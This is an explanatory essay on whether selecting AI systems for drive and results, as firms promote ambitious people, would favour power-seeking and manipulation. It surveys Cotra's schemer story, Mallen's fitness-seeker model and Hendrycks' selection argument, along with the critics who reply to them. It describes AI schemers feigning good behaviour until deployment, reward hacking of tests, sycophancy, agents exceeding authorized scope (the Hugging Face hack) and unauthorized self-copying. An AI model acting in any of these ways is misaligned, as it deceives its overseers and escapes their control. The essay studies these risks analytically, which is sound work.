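# What hiring and promoting ambitious people suggests about selecting driven AI systems

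## What the comparison claims

Many people suspect that when firms hire and promote for drive and results, they end up with managers who crave power, overrate themselves or manipulate others. Some writers on AI safety, the study of how AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it, have extended this suspicion to AI systems.

A firm that needs a sales manager might promote its best seller. Sales figures are easy to compare, and the promotion teaches everyone else on the sales floor that selling well is rewarded, but the best seller may not be able to run a team. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) defines the Peter Principle as promoting workers who excel in their current roles at the expense of those who would make the best managers. Similarly, an AI developer with several versions of a new model, the trained program at the heart of an AI system, might give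 each version the same long jobs, count how many it finishes without human help, and release the version with the highest count. Developers do keep such counts. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, claimed in November 2026 that its agents (AI systems that carry out a job over many steps) finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

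Both the firm and the developer practise selection on results: they choose by a measured outcome and pay little regard to how the seller or the model reached it. The Peter Principle is a worry about skill, since a good seller may simply be bad at managing. The comparison with AI concerns disposition, and it runs like this:

1. In organizations, selecting people for drive and results raises unwanted traits: power-seeking, overconfidence and a readiness to manipulate.
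2. Developers select AI systems for drive and results in a relevantly similar way.
3. Developers should therefore expect the same traits in their AI systems.
4. AI systems therefore need restraints like those that organizations place on ambitious people.

The comparison depends on two factual claims, that selecting for drive has this effect on people and that developers select AI systems much as firms select staff, and either could be false. Even if both are true, expecting the same effect in AI requires assuming that whatever raises the traits in people is also at work in AI development. If ambitious people manipulate others because humans care about status, similar selection gives no reason to expect manipulation from a system that does not care about status. The call for similar restraints also assumes that the restraints act on something people and AI systems share. A bonus that pays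 out after five years restrains somebody who wants the money, but it is not obvious what it would do to a language model.

The conclusion could also be true even if the inference fails. Someone who thinks the stories about ruthless executives are exaggerated may still have reasons, unrelated to workplaces, to expect AI systems to seek power.

### The traits

Drive here means the disposition to take initiative, persist and aim for large results. The word applies to people and to AI systems and implies no feelings in either. Power-seeking means trying to gain or keep control over people, resources or decisions beyond what the assigned task requires. A project manager who hoards engineers so that a rival department goes without is seeking power, but asking for two more engineers because the deadline requires them is not power-seeking. Similarly, an AI system can use the access its job requires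 without seeking power, but it is seeking power if it collects passwords or computing capacity that the job does not call for.

Three further traits, narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, come from personality psychology. Paulhus and Williams (2002) named them the dark triad in *The Dark Triad of personality*. The traits overlap but are distinct, and all three involve self-promotion, emotional coldness, duplicity and aggressiveness to varying degrees. For each trait, the table gives its core, based on *Dark Personalities in the Workplace* (Schyns, Braun and Wisse, 2019), and a statement from a short questionnaire on the triad, taken from the list in *Modified order of the SD3 items*. Respondents rate how far they agree with each statement.

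| Trait | Core | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | Entitlement, self-absorption, a constant need for admiration | "I know that I am special because everyone keeps telling me so" |
| Machiavellianism | Strategic manipulation for personal gain, distrust, cynicism about morality | "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way" |
| Psychopathy | Callousness, impulsiveness, little guilt or empathy | "Payback needs to be quick and nasty" |

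Workplace research mostly treats these traits as matters of degree, with most people somewhere in the middle. A "narcissist" in these studies is usually a person with a high score, not someone with a diagnosis. Agreeing with "People see me as a natural leader" counts towards narcissism on the same questionnaire, but a modest person whose colleagues do treat them as a leader might well agree with it. Some of any correlation between narcissism and leadership may therefore come from how the questionnaire is worded.

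Overconfident people overrate their own ability or the accuracy of their judgement, and so underrate risk. Overconfidence is easier to detect than the dark traits because people's opinions of themselves can be compared with facts. Paulhus and Williams tested for what they call self-enhancement in two ways. They compared students' ratings of their own intelligence with their scores on a test, and they asked the students how familiar they were with 90 people, events and things, a fifth of which did not exist.

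An AI system can fill in a personality questionnaire, but its answers may not match what it does when it has a task to finish. So the comparison has to be based on behavior: what the system takes, what it conceals, how confident it says it is, and how often it is right.

*Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) separates leadership emergence from leadership effectiveness, a distinction lost in everyday talk of "successful leaders". Leadership emergence is how far others see a person as a leader or choose them as one, typically while knowing little about that person's performance. Leadership effectiveness is how well the leader then guides the group towards its goals, and researchers judge it by the group's results or by ratings from superiors, colleagues and subordinates. Leaders' ratings of themselves are a poor guide when the trait under study is a high opinion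 of oneself. A trait can help someone become a leader without making them more effective, and can even make them less effective. For an AI system, the closest equivalent to emergence is being released and adopted, and the closest equivalent to effectiveness is how well its work serves the people who rely on it months later.

### Reading a correlation of 0.1 or 0.3

Most of the human evidence consists of correlations. A correlation, written *r*, ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how well a straight-line rule can predict a person's score on one measure from their score on another. The prediction is exact at 1 or −1, while at 0 knowing the first score doesn't help. Most correlations in this field are much closer to 0 than to either extreme, and interpreting them takes some practice.

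Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, explain a simple way to convert a correlation, *r*, into numbers of people. Suppose a company has 200 employees, 100 high in some trait and 100 low, and promotes half of the 200. If the trait is irrelevant, 50 from each group are promoted. Otherwise the number of promoted high scorers is 50 + 100*r*/2. A correlation of 0.1 gives 55 high scorers and 45 low ones, and a correlation of 0.3 gives 65 and 35. This method overstates the gap when the researcher has made the two groups by splitting a continuous measure at its midpoint. Funder and Ozer give 50 + 100*r*/3 as a closer approximation for that case, which yields roughly 53 and 47 at 0.1, and 60 and 40 at 0.3. So even with a correlation of 0.3, many of those promoted are modest, considerate people.

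Everyday correlations are also useful for comparison. The correlation between taking an antihistamine and relief from sneezing is about 0.11, between being male and weighing more is 0.26, and between altitude and temperature is −0.34, which is negative because higher places tend to be colder. Funder and Ozer call 0.1 small for any single event and 0.3 large. An older convention puts small, medium and large at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, but *Correlational effect size benchmarks*, a survey of 147,328 correlations from two journals of work psychology, found that the actual dividing lines were about a third to a half of those values.

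Some authors square the correlation and report that 0.3 "explains only 9% of the variance". Funder and Ozer think this is misleading. In their example, a game pays 5 cents when a nickel lands heads and 10 cents when a dime does. The coins correlate with the payoff at 0.45 and 0.89, which correctly reflects that the dime matters twice as much. Squaring the correlations makes the dime appear to matter four times as much.

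Small correlations can also add up. Suppose a trait has a correlation of 0.1 with promotion, which favors high scorers 53 to 47, and the same odds apply at five promotions in a row. High scorers would then outnumber low scorers at the top by a little under two to one. This is a hypothetical calculation, and it fails if the trait stops helping once colleagues know the person well. A correlation between narcissism and promotion could also arise because narcissists win promotion more often or because promotion makes people more narcissistic.

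### Where selection happens in AI development

A developer can favour drive at several points, beginning with the rewards it uses in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for the models in ChatGPT. Engineers start with a base model pre-trained on a large body of data and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts, a set of reward signals scores the responses, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. For an agent, the signal can simply be whether it completed the task.

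Developers also choose among trained versions of a model. OpenAI tries out many small changes to its training separately, then combines them into a single candidate and tests it on mathematics, coding, conversation and general usefulness. At this stage the developer somewhat resembles a promotion board, because it compares different versions by their scores.

The decision to release a model is based on other evidence: safety tests, the impressions of in-house experts who spend time with the model, and a trial in which a small number of users try the new version. This evidence can conflict. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT‑4o model because users in the trial liked it, although some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout because the updated model flattered people and endorsed their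 doubts and anger.

After release, customers choose which models to use, and developers compete for them with claims about how well their models complete work. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) promoted one new model for its "fast end-to-end task completion" and another for the hardest long projects. The same month, OpenAI promoted its GPT‑6.2 Astra by claiming that it scored 5.5 points higher than a rival's model on a test of agents, at 5% of the cost, according to TechRadar's Norwegian report *OpenAI har nettopp lansert GPT-6.2* (2026). Customers' reactions also influence training. The update that OpenAI withdrew had used their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal.

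### Choosing and shaping

"Selection" can mean choosing among existing options, as when a firm fills a post with one of five candidates without changing any of them. It can also mean shaping, in which a trainer changes the agent itself by rewarding some acts and not others.

The difference between selection and shaping matters because unwanted traits would arise differently in each. When a firm selects people, the danger is correlated selection, in which a trait nobody chose for becomes more common because it goes together with the trait the firm wanted. If bold sellers also tend to be vain, a firm that promotes for boldness will also promote more vain people. But the two traits must already go together among the candidates, and the firm cannot end up with a trait that none of them has. Shaping needs no pool of candidates and can produce a disposition that was not there before. Whether it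 does depends on which acts earn the reward and on what else changes in the agent as those acts become more frequent.

Organizations both select people and shape them. A promotion, as Benson and colleagues point out, places a person in a role and also rewards effort in the role below, so people adapt to whatever gets others promoted. Still, employers mostly select, because they work with adults whose characters have largely formed, whereas most of the work in AI development is shaping the system, with some selection among versions.

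The best-known version of the hiring comparison blurs the difference between choosing a candidate and shaping one. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, without résumés or references. Some applicants are "saints" who want to help, some are "sycophants" who will do whatever pleases the child in the short run, and some are "schemers" who want the company for their own ends. All three kinds can pass any test the child can devise. The applicants in the story already differ before anyone interviews them. Training, as Cotra goes on to explain, repeatedly makes small adjustments to the connections in one network, so it doesn't start with a ready-made schemer that could be selected.

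Her worry does not depend on the waiting room, though. Rewards are based on outward behaviour, and several dispositions can produce the same behaviour for as long as the tests last. The story does not settle which disposition training tends to produce, and she reports that optimists and pessimists disagree about this.

### Three positions

On one view, the comparison holds because drive and power-seeking go together for a reason that applies to AI systems as well as people. Control over resources and decisions helps with almost any large aim, so pressure for results will tend to produce power-seeking in both offices and training runs.

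Critics of the comparison reply that an employer takes people more or less as they come, whereas a developer designs an AI system, setting the rewards, testing the outcome and training again if needed. They therefore consider the vices of ambitious executives weak evidence about what a model will do.

Others care more about the limits of the job than about the trait. They regard ambition as useful, in people and perhaps in AI systems, provided that somebody sets and enforces the authorized scope, meaning the actions the employee or system has permission to take.

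Much of this disagreement is factual. If selfish and manipulative people do not rise faster than others, or rise only slightly faster, the comparison is much weaker, whatever is true of AI. It is also much weaker if rewarding results does not favour the overconfident, the lucky and the rule-breakers. The critics' case depends mostly on whether training an AI system for results produces the same combination of traits. Those who would rely on limited authority have to show that organizations can screen ambitious people, restrain them and remove them when necessary, and that the same methods work on AI systems.

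## The case that selecting for drive also selects for power-seeking

Selecting on results will not keep out ruthless candidates if they can match the sales figures or test scores of conscientious ones, and it will favour them if ruthlessness helps to produce those results. Writers on management have made this argument about people, as have writers on AI safety about models.

### Confidence mistaken for competence

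In *Why Do So Many Incompetent Men Become Leaders?* (2013), the business psychologist Chamorro-Premuzic argues that men outnumber women in management because organizations mistake confidence for competence. People take arrogance, when it comes with charm, for leadership potential, he writes, and men display more of it. He adds that groups without a leader tend to choose self-centred, overconfident and narcissistic members. Yet he holds that arrogant people are worse at leading, which requires building a team that performs and persuading its members to put the group ahead of their own interests.

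Chamorro-Premuzic's evidence does not fully support his conclusion. He cites personality scores from thousands of managers in 40 countries that show men as more arrogant, manipulative and risk-prone, but he does not give the size of the gap. *Men outnumber women in leadership because we mistake confidence for competence* (Chamorro-Premuzic, 2019) adds a study in which male and female leaders wore badges that recorded what they did and said for weeks. The men and women behaved and performed alike, yet the men were promoted much more often. That looks like prejudice, because men who behaved no differently are unlikely to have won promotion by displaying more confidence.

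Evidence about manipulative people is more direct. Robert Hare, the psychologist who developed a standard checklist for psychopathy, told a police audience in 2002 that some psychopaths are in the boardroom, and newspapers spread the remark. *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) looked for psychopaths among 203 managers and professionals whom seven companies had picked for management training. Babiak, who was consulting for the companies, scored each person on the checklist after interviewing them, observing them at work and talking with their boss, colleagues and subordinates. The paper then compared these scores with the companies' own ratings.

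| Company rating | Correlation with psychopathy score |
|---|---|
| Communication skills | 0.33 |
| Strategic thinking | 0.30 |
| Creativity and innovation | 0.27 |
| Leadership skills | 0.04 |
| Performance appraisal | −0.41 |
| Management style | −0.49 |
| Being a team player | −0.71 |

Most of these correlations are large for personality research. People with more psychopathic traits struck those around them as good communicators with vision, but their bosses rated their work poorly. Nine people scored 25 or more out of 40 for psychopathic traits, while the sample's average was under 4. Two of the nine were vice-presidents and two were directors, and their companies had put them forward for development despite having their bad reviews on file. Babiak and colleagues conclude that presenting oneself well can outweigh a poor record.

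Yet within the sample, psychopathy had no relation to rank (*r* = 0.02) or to whether the company had marked someone as having high potential. If such people have an advantage, it may come earlier, when companies decide whom to invite. About 5.9% of the sample reached a score that researchers treat as a sign of possible psychopathy, against 1.2% of a community sample. But that was only 12 of 203 people, and the sample's average score was slightly below the community's. Babiak also did all the scoring himself, after hearing what colleagues thought of each person, which may have inflated the link between psychopathy and being a poor team player. The study is decent evidence that manipulative people make a good impression, but weak evidence that they get promoted faster.

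### The heir's three tests

In Cotra's 2021 comparison, an eight-year-old heir who must hire an adult to run a trillion-dollar company faces an extreme form of the same difficulty. The child could ask every applicant to explain a plan and pick the one that makes most sense. But the child cannot tell a good plan from a bad one, so a sycophant may win with a plan that pleases the child and ruins the company, and a schemer can say whatever will get them hired. The child could instead show the applicants how to make decisions and hire the closest imitator. A sycophant who really made every decision like an eight-year-old would soon ruin the company, and a schemer would imitate the child faithfully until the job was secure. Or the child could put each applicant in charge for a trial period and hire whoever made the child happiest or added most to the bank account.

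The trial period selects candidates by their results. Saints, sycophants and schemers can all do well in it, and lengthening it doesn't help much, because a schemer who wants control of the company has good reason to run it well until the trial ends.

Language models are trained, not recruited from a pool of applicants, so Cotra has to explain why training would produce anything other than a saint. She argues that several rules often fit the training examples equally well. Suppose a network learns to recognise "thneebs", an invented kind of object, from examples that are all red and all the same shape. People assume that the shape matters, but researchers have found that networks usually go by the colour. Both rules get every training example right, so the examples don't favour the one that the programmers had in mind.

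Goals could be tied in the same way. A model that gives financial advice and earns reward when its customers make money might learn to serve them, or it might become a sycophant and put them into Ponzi schemes, whose reported returns look excellent. A schemer would take longer to develop. A model in training to design drugs does better as it learns more chemistry and physics, and it might come to pursue that knowledge for its own sake. In time it could work out that it is in training, that its developers want drugs, and that they would retrain it if it pursued physics openly. It would then design drugs as well as it could, pass every test, and wait until after release to pursue physics with particle colliders. Money, equipment and freedom from interference would help it do so, which would give it a reason to seek power even though nobody trained it to.

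The story is a hypothesis, and Cotra calls her own view of the danger "fairly unstable", though she puts significant weight on the pessimistic side. Two of the disagreements she lists matter most here. The first is whether models will have long-term goals at all or will act more like tools, out of habit and within a narrow context. The second is how easily training produces a saint. Optimists expect a model rewarded for honest answers that people can check to also be honest when people can't check, while pessimists expect training to produce schemers more easily.

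### The behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen proposed the behavioral selection model in December 2025. It does without applicants and starts from motivations, meaning whatever inside an AI system makes it favour some outcomes over others, with no feelings implied. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives the central hypothesis: a pattern of this kind that causes itself to have influence in deployment, the system's working life after release, is more likely to have that influence. With a coding agent, the process would go like this:

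1. A motivation leads the agent to act in certain ways, such as writing code that passes the tests.
2. Those actions earn a high reward.
3. Training strengthens whatever produced the high-reward actions, and the developer releases a version that scores well.
4. The motivation therefore helps to determine what the released agent does.
5. That influence brings further things within reach, such as access to other systems or a part in building the next model.

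A motivation can aim at any link in this chain and still survive, as long as it produces actions that earn reward. *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen's follow-up for the AI safety group Redwood Research, sorts the surviving motivations into three families. Kludges are bundles of habits that happen to earn reward, such as flattering the user or writing the expected answers to known tests into the code. Fitness-seekers aim at reward or at being deployed. Schemers aim at something that deployment makes possible, and seek reward only as a means to it.

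Given the same task and tests, well-adapted fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges all write much the same code. The reward depends on the code, so training strengthens all three motivations about equally, and the developer cannot tell from a high score which one is at work. Something other than the score must determine which motivation develops. Mallen suggests that simplicity does, because training reinforces a single aim that applies everywhere more often than it reinforces any one habit in a patchwork. This favors fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. But a schemer must also reason that reward is worth having only for the sake of some later goal. Since that reasoning never changes what the agent does in training, it may fade, leaving a fitness-seeker.

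An agent that only wants to do the job can also write good code, but it scores lower than one that exploits flaws in the scoring, such as a test that accepts a wrong answer that is easier to produce than the right one. Training then favours the agent that exploits the flaw. Developers can partly address this with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training to exploit such flaws, so that a model that does so is only following instructions. Critics of the comparison emphasise such remedies, which employers can't apply to candidates, and Redwood Research agrees that fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise.

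Fitness-seekers need not want power. One that aims only at the reward for its current job has little use for control beyond that job. But developers could make matters worse by how they respond to test results. In what Redwood Research calls an honest test, developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training inside an isolated computer. A model that aims at reward would, if it believed the offer, set its reward to the maximum and so reveal its aim. If the developers then train until no model fails the test, they may end up with one that aims at staying deployed and declines the offer to protect its position. Such a model would behave well as long as misbehaviour could get it withdrawn. It might take power once it could do so safely, since nobody can withdraw a system that is in full control. A developer in a race who keeps getting models with the wrong aims can release one anyway,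 train harder against the warning signs, or lose the race.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that AI misbehaviour, though still somewhat incoherent, increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, and that fitness-seekers are in many ways safer than schemers. The behavioral selection model does not establish either point, because it is a way of reasoning about what selection would favour. It assumes that selection is strong enough to remove motivations that score even slightly worse, and it does not estimate how likely each family of motivations is to prevail.

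### Competition among developers

Even a developer who solved these problems would have rivals, and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition will favour selfish AI systems whatever any one developer intends. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions. Developers produce many different systems, they build new ones from old ones or copy a rival's success, and customers adopt some far more widely than others.

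Scrupulous AI agents can lose sales in such a market. If one marketing agent never breaks the law and another breaks it when nobody will find out, the two will usually do the same work, but the second will occasionally have a profitable option that the first lacks. Over time it will show better results, and firms that use it will gain on firms that don't. Agents that are hard to remove also have an advantage. A firm can easily switch off an agent that does one separate task, but it will hesitate to switch off one that its daily operations depend on, so agents of that kind will tend to accumulate.

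*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* uses "selfish" for traits that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans, even without selfish intent. An AI manager that lays off thousands of workers counts, and so does an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. Competition may well favour selfishness in this wide sense, since customers would pay for both. Power-seeking is narrower, because it means taking control that the task does not need. Customers have good reason to avoid a product that does this to them, so competition would favour power-seeking only if they didn't notice it or found the product too useful to give up.

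### Four routes from drive to power-seeking

These writers have different mechanisms in mind, and evidence against one may not count against another. Drive could lead to power-seeking in at least four ways.

One way that selecting for drive could also select for power-seeking is through correlated selection, if driven people are more often manipulative and hungry for control. This would carry over to AI only if models had a similar bundle of traits, perhaps because they learned from human writing in which ambition and ruthlessness go together. The claim about people would be wrong if drive were nearly unrelated to the dark triad (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy), or if people high in those traits rose no faster than others. Babiak and colleagues found no link between psychopathy and rank in their sample, which is weak evidence against the claim. A developer could test for a similar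 correlation in AI by comparing many trained versions of a model and checking whether the ones that finish more work also take more access than they need.

Control also helps to get results. A manager with more staff can meet a harder target, and an agent with more computing capacity can finish a larger job. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how networks could learn to plan towards goals of broad scope and, if those goals are not the intended ones, could seek power after release. This route doesn't depend on status or vanity, so it should transfer to AI more readily than a correlation between human traits. It requires an agent that plans, and a goal that extends far enough ahead for extra control to help. Redwood Research notes that a system rewarded after one short task would hardly have time to seize anything, whereas one that treats its whole deployment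 as a single long job might. Developers who select for longer and longer jobs may be giving their systems longer-term goals. Evidence against this route would be agents that get steadily better at long jobs yet keep passing up chances to gain control that would help but that the job does not require.

An evaluator may reward candidates for looking successful rather than for succeeding. This helps both Chamorro-Premuzic's confident candidate and Cotra's sycophant. The weakness is in the evaluation, so it makes little difference whether the candidate is human. The problem can arise even without training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that someone who generates many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one can end up favouring a narrow trick that fools the scorer, even though the model has not changed. At first, this leads to deception. It becomes power-seeking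 when the surest way to look good is to control the measurement, as when Cotra imagines sycophants altering the cameras and sensors that people rely on.

Researchers can test for this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examines whether a coding model changes its code according to what it believes the grader rewards, even in trivial choices such as single or double quotation marks. The paper predicts that reward-seeking will be most pronounced where reinforcement learning has been most intensive, and it starts with coding partly because developers train models so extensively on it. If a model's code stayed the same whatever it believed about the grader, that would be evidence against reward-seeking, at least in coding. Redwood Research also suggests keeping some high-quality measure of the work out of training and using it only for evaluation. If that measure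 rises along with the training score, the model is probably getting better at the work and not just at scoring well in training.

Finally, when many managers gamble, a few get spectacular results, and a firm that promotes on results will promote some lucky gamblers and credit them with good judgement. The same could happen with AI agents or automatic trading rules, even without human motives, as long as candidates differ in how much risk they take. This kind of selection produces overconfidence more directly than power-seeking, but it can produce both when the gamble is to exceed one's authorized scope, as when an agent uses a password nobody gave it, finishes the job early and escapes notice.

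Repeated trials can show whether an agent's lead is luck. A manager makes only so many big decisions in a career, but a developer can run the same agent on the same job a thousand times and see whether the lead disappears. Repetition doesn't help when the harm is too rare or too slow to show up in testing, because the reckless agent then scores better however many times the developer runs the test.

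## The case that AI systems are designed, not hired

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will favour selfish AI systems. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development is more like breeding dogs than like evolution in the wild. They argue that fierce competition need not produce selfish machines, because people decide which machines to copy.

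### Breeding and blind selection

Dog breeding meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, since puppies differ, they take after their parents, and some dogs leave more offspring than others. Yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient breeds by killing dogs that attacked people or keeping them from breeding. A wild animal that looks after itself first usually leaves more offspring, but that advantage disappears when a person with other preferences decides which animals breed. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI systems meet the minimal conditions, as dogs do, and then predicts the selfishness that tends to come from blind selection, where nobody chooses.

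The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has proposed that a process can be more or less Darwinian. AI development is less Darwinian than biological evolution in several respects. Engineers can make changes on purpose, with some idea of what each will do, while mutations are accidents. They can also replace a whole design at once, and they copy good ideas from rival companies, so an AI system may descend from designs made by many companies. Most importantly, people choose which systems to develop and release, so GPT-5 did not come from GPT-4 making slightly different copies of itself that then competed.

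The argument holds only while people control the copying. Biologists commonly judge whether an animal is domesticated by whether people control its reproduction, and many regard house cats as half-domesticated at best because most cats choose their own mates. An AI system that copied itself without supervision would have "gone feral". If its copies also varied and competed for computing time and money, Boudry and Friederich would expect much the same outcome as Hendrycks does.

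Commercial pressure could also lead the people in control to select for the wrong things. Boudry and Friederich respond that airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safe flights, regulators insist on them, and accidents are expensive. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But manipulation, unlike a crash, is often hidden from customers. The users who tried OpenAI's flattering GPT‑4o update in 2025 liked it, so in that case customers were selecting for the fault.

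Boudry and Friederich concede that domestication does not guarantee safety. Breeders made some fighting dogs vicious on purpose, and an army could do the same with AI weapons. Breeders also worked for centuries without understanding inheritance, and some of their potatoes turned out poisonous. Deep learning, the method behind current AI, is similarly opaque. They also concede that a model that understood how its developers select models could hide the traits they would reject.

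Boudry and Friederich answer this last point by arguing that a model needs selfish aims before it has any reason to hide them, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, who expects selfishness to build up over many generations of systems. It does not answer Cotra, who describes a schemer that picks up its aim as a by-product of a single course of training. Boudry and Friederich set such cases aside, along with the argument that control is useful for almost any goal.

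The breeding analogy has another problem as an objection to the comparison with hiring. Employers also choose deliberately and have preferences about character, yet they still promote people they come to regret promoting. So foresight alone does not ensure a good choice. When breeders do better than promotion boards, it is because they see the results of their choices and select again over many generations, from animals whose breeding they control.

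### Dominance as a primate trait

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people who fear an AI takeover wrongly assume intelligence brings a wish to dominate. The two seem inseparable because our ancestors were social and often violent primates, among whom intelligence helped individuals gain rank and rank helped them reproduce. But intelligence is only a means of reaching goals, and it creates no more desire to rule than horns do. Animals get their goals from instincts that evolved because they helped survival and reproduction. AI systems didn't evolve that way, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

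Zador and LeCun support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking is linked to testosterone more than to intelligence. They add that people who seek power are rarely the smartest, but they offer no data.

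LeCun has since applied the argument to workplaces. In a social media post reported in The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, he wrote that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss. Leaders often have smarter staff who do not want the top job, he wrote, and developers will build AI systems on that pattern. In February 2026 he told a conference in India that people want to dominate because they are social animals who crave prestige, and that machines will want to dominate only "if we hardwire it into them", according to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026).

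The clever, contented adviser is a good example of intelligence without ambition. But the comparison with hiring is about drive, and firms that promote people for drive and results tend to pass over such advisers. Showing that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate does not settle what happens when developers reward a system for initiative, persistence and large results.

A system could also take control without wanting prestige, simply because the job goes faster with more computers. *Instrumental succession*, a 2026 article, is sceptical of this too. It argues that a system will plan to preserve itself only if it already has some stake in its own survival or a fixed goal to protect, and that nobody has identified a clear mechanism that would produce such dispositions. This objection has some force against general claims about all intelligent machines, but less against an agent that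 developers have trained to pursue one large job for days, since such training might well supply the fixed goal.

LeCun's own explanation of a recent incident suggests that a wish to dominate matters little. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. If he is right, agents with no desire for power went far beyond their authorized scope because that was a way to do the task. The origins of primate dominance are therefore no reason to expect agents to stay within their scope, though better sandboxes would help.

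Yann LeCun made his case again in Seoul on 12 October 2026. He called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, given proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He also said that current systems are not smart enough to control humanity and that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers (Park, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, in Korean). These claims about current abilities and safeguards could stop being true as models improve.

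In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun himself calls for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", and contrasts them with large language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* describes his alternative as AI built around explicit objectives, with guardrails as part of the construction. The claim that AI systems are designed would fit such systems much better than it fits current language models.

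### What a developer can do that an employer cannot

An employer picks from people it did not make. If the best seller in the office bullies junior staff, the firm can promote them anyway, pass them over, or warn them and hope they change. A developer whose coding agent hides failed tests can penalise the hiding while still rewarding good code. Correlated selection, where choosing for one trait brings unwanted traits with it, is therefore less of a concern for AI than for people. It is still a concern because developers also choose among finished versions, and because they can penalise only the hiding that somebody catches.

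Human traits may also be correlated for reasons that do not apply to AI systems. A model has no testosterone, and it did not grow up among classmates competing for status. These differences are a good reason not to assume that the size of any correlation between drive and manipulation among managers carries over to AI systems. But they do not show that an AI system's traits are independent. Training could link traits that are separate in people, and we could not predict those links from experience with managers.

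People who want power tend to apply for powerful posts, so a board that picked applicants at random might still appoint a higher proportion of power-seekers than exists in the general population. This self-selection doesn't happen when a developer compares six versions of a model, because the models don't choose to be candidates. The difference would shrink if AI systems gained influence over which systems people use, for instance by advising firms on what to buy.

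A developer can also return to a saved copy of a model, change the reward, train it again and compare the results. A firm that regrets ten years of promoting people on sales figures cannot rerun those years with the same people and promote them on how their teams fared. This difference may be the most valuable one for research, because it lets people test the effect of rewarding results by experiment. Retraining is less dependable as a safeguard, because large training runs are expensive, a company in a race may not want to repeat one, and retraining until a model passes every test can backfire, as Redwood Research warns.

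### What a breeder cannot see

Darwin described a limit on breeders that also applies to AI developers. In a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, he wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature acts on every internal organ. A breeder who wants gentle dogs can select only those that behave gently while someone is watching.

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (two biologists and an AI researcher), distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and control erodes. The three consider ecosystem scenarios more dangerous, and Boudry agrees. But their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that breeding can go wrong too, because developers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which limits how well they can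 test for rare catastrophic failures.

Suppose an agent does something disastrous in one job out of 100,000. A developer who tests it on 10,000 jobs has about a 90% chance of seeing no disasters. If customers then give the agent ten million jobs, they should expect around a hundred disasters. Selecting the best-behaved version for several generations would not help much, because a version with this fault would usually do as well on the tests as one without it.

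Intelligence could widen the gap between the traits breeders observe and the traits they get. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' website, points out that people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves, and that an AI system more intelligent than people might behave in ways nobody selected for.

The two sides also disagree about how secure human control of copying is. Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that current methods of varying and selecting prompts or whole models still count as domestication, because people define the tests and control reproduction at each stage. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, or without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They acknowledge that this is not yet a result of evolution. Copying in an experiment does not create a population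 that varies and competes, so Boudry seems closer to right about the present. But his case depends on developers maintaining control, and Rana and Singh (2026) note in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators have no measurable threshold for when a system is evolvable enough to need such controls.

Language models raise a different problem for the critics, because developers first train them to predict text, most of it written by people. That text includes many ambitious characters who scheme, flatter and cling to office. To predict it well, a model has to learn which traits go together in people, or at least in writing about them. Later rewarding the model for boldness and persistence might therefore also bring out traits such as scheming and flattery, although nobody programmed them in.

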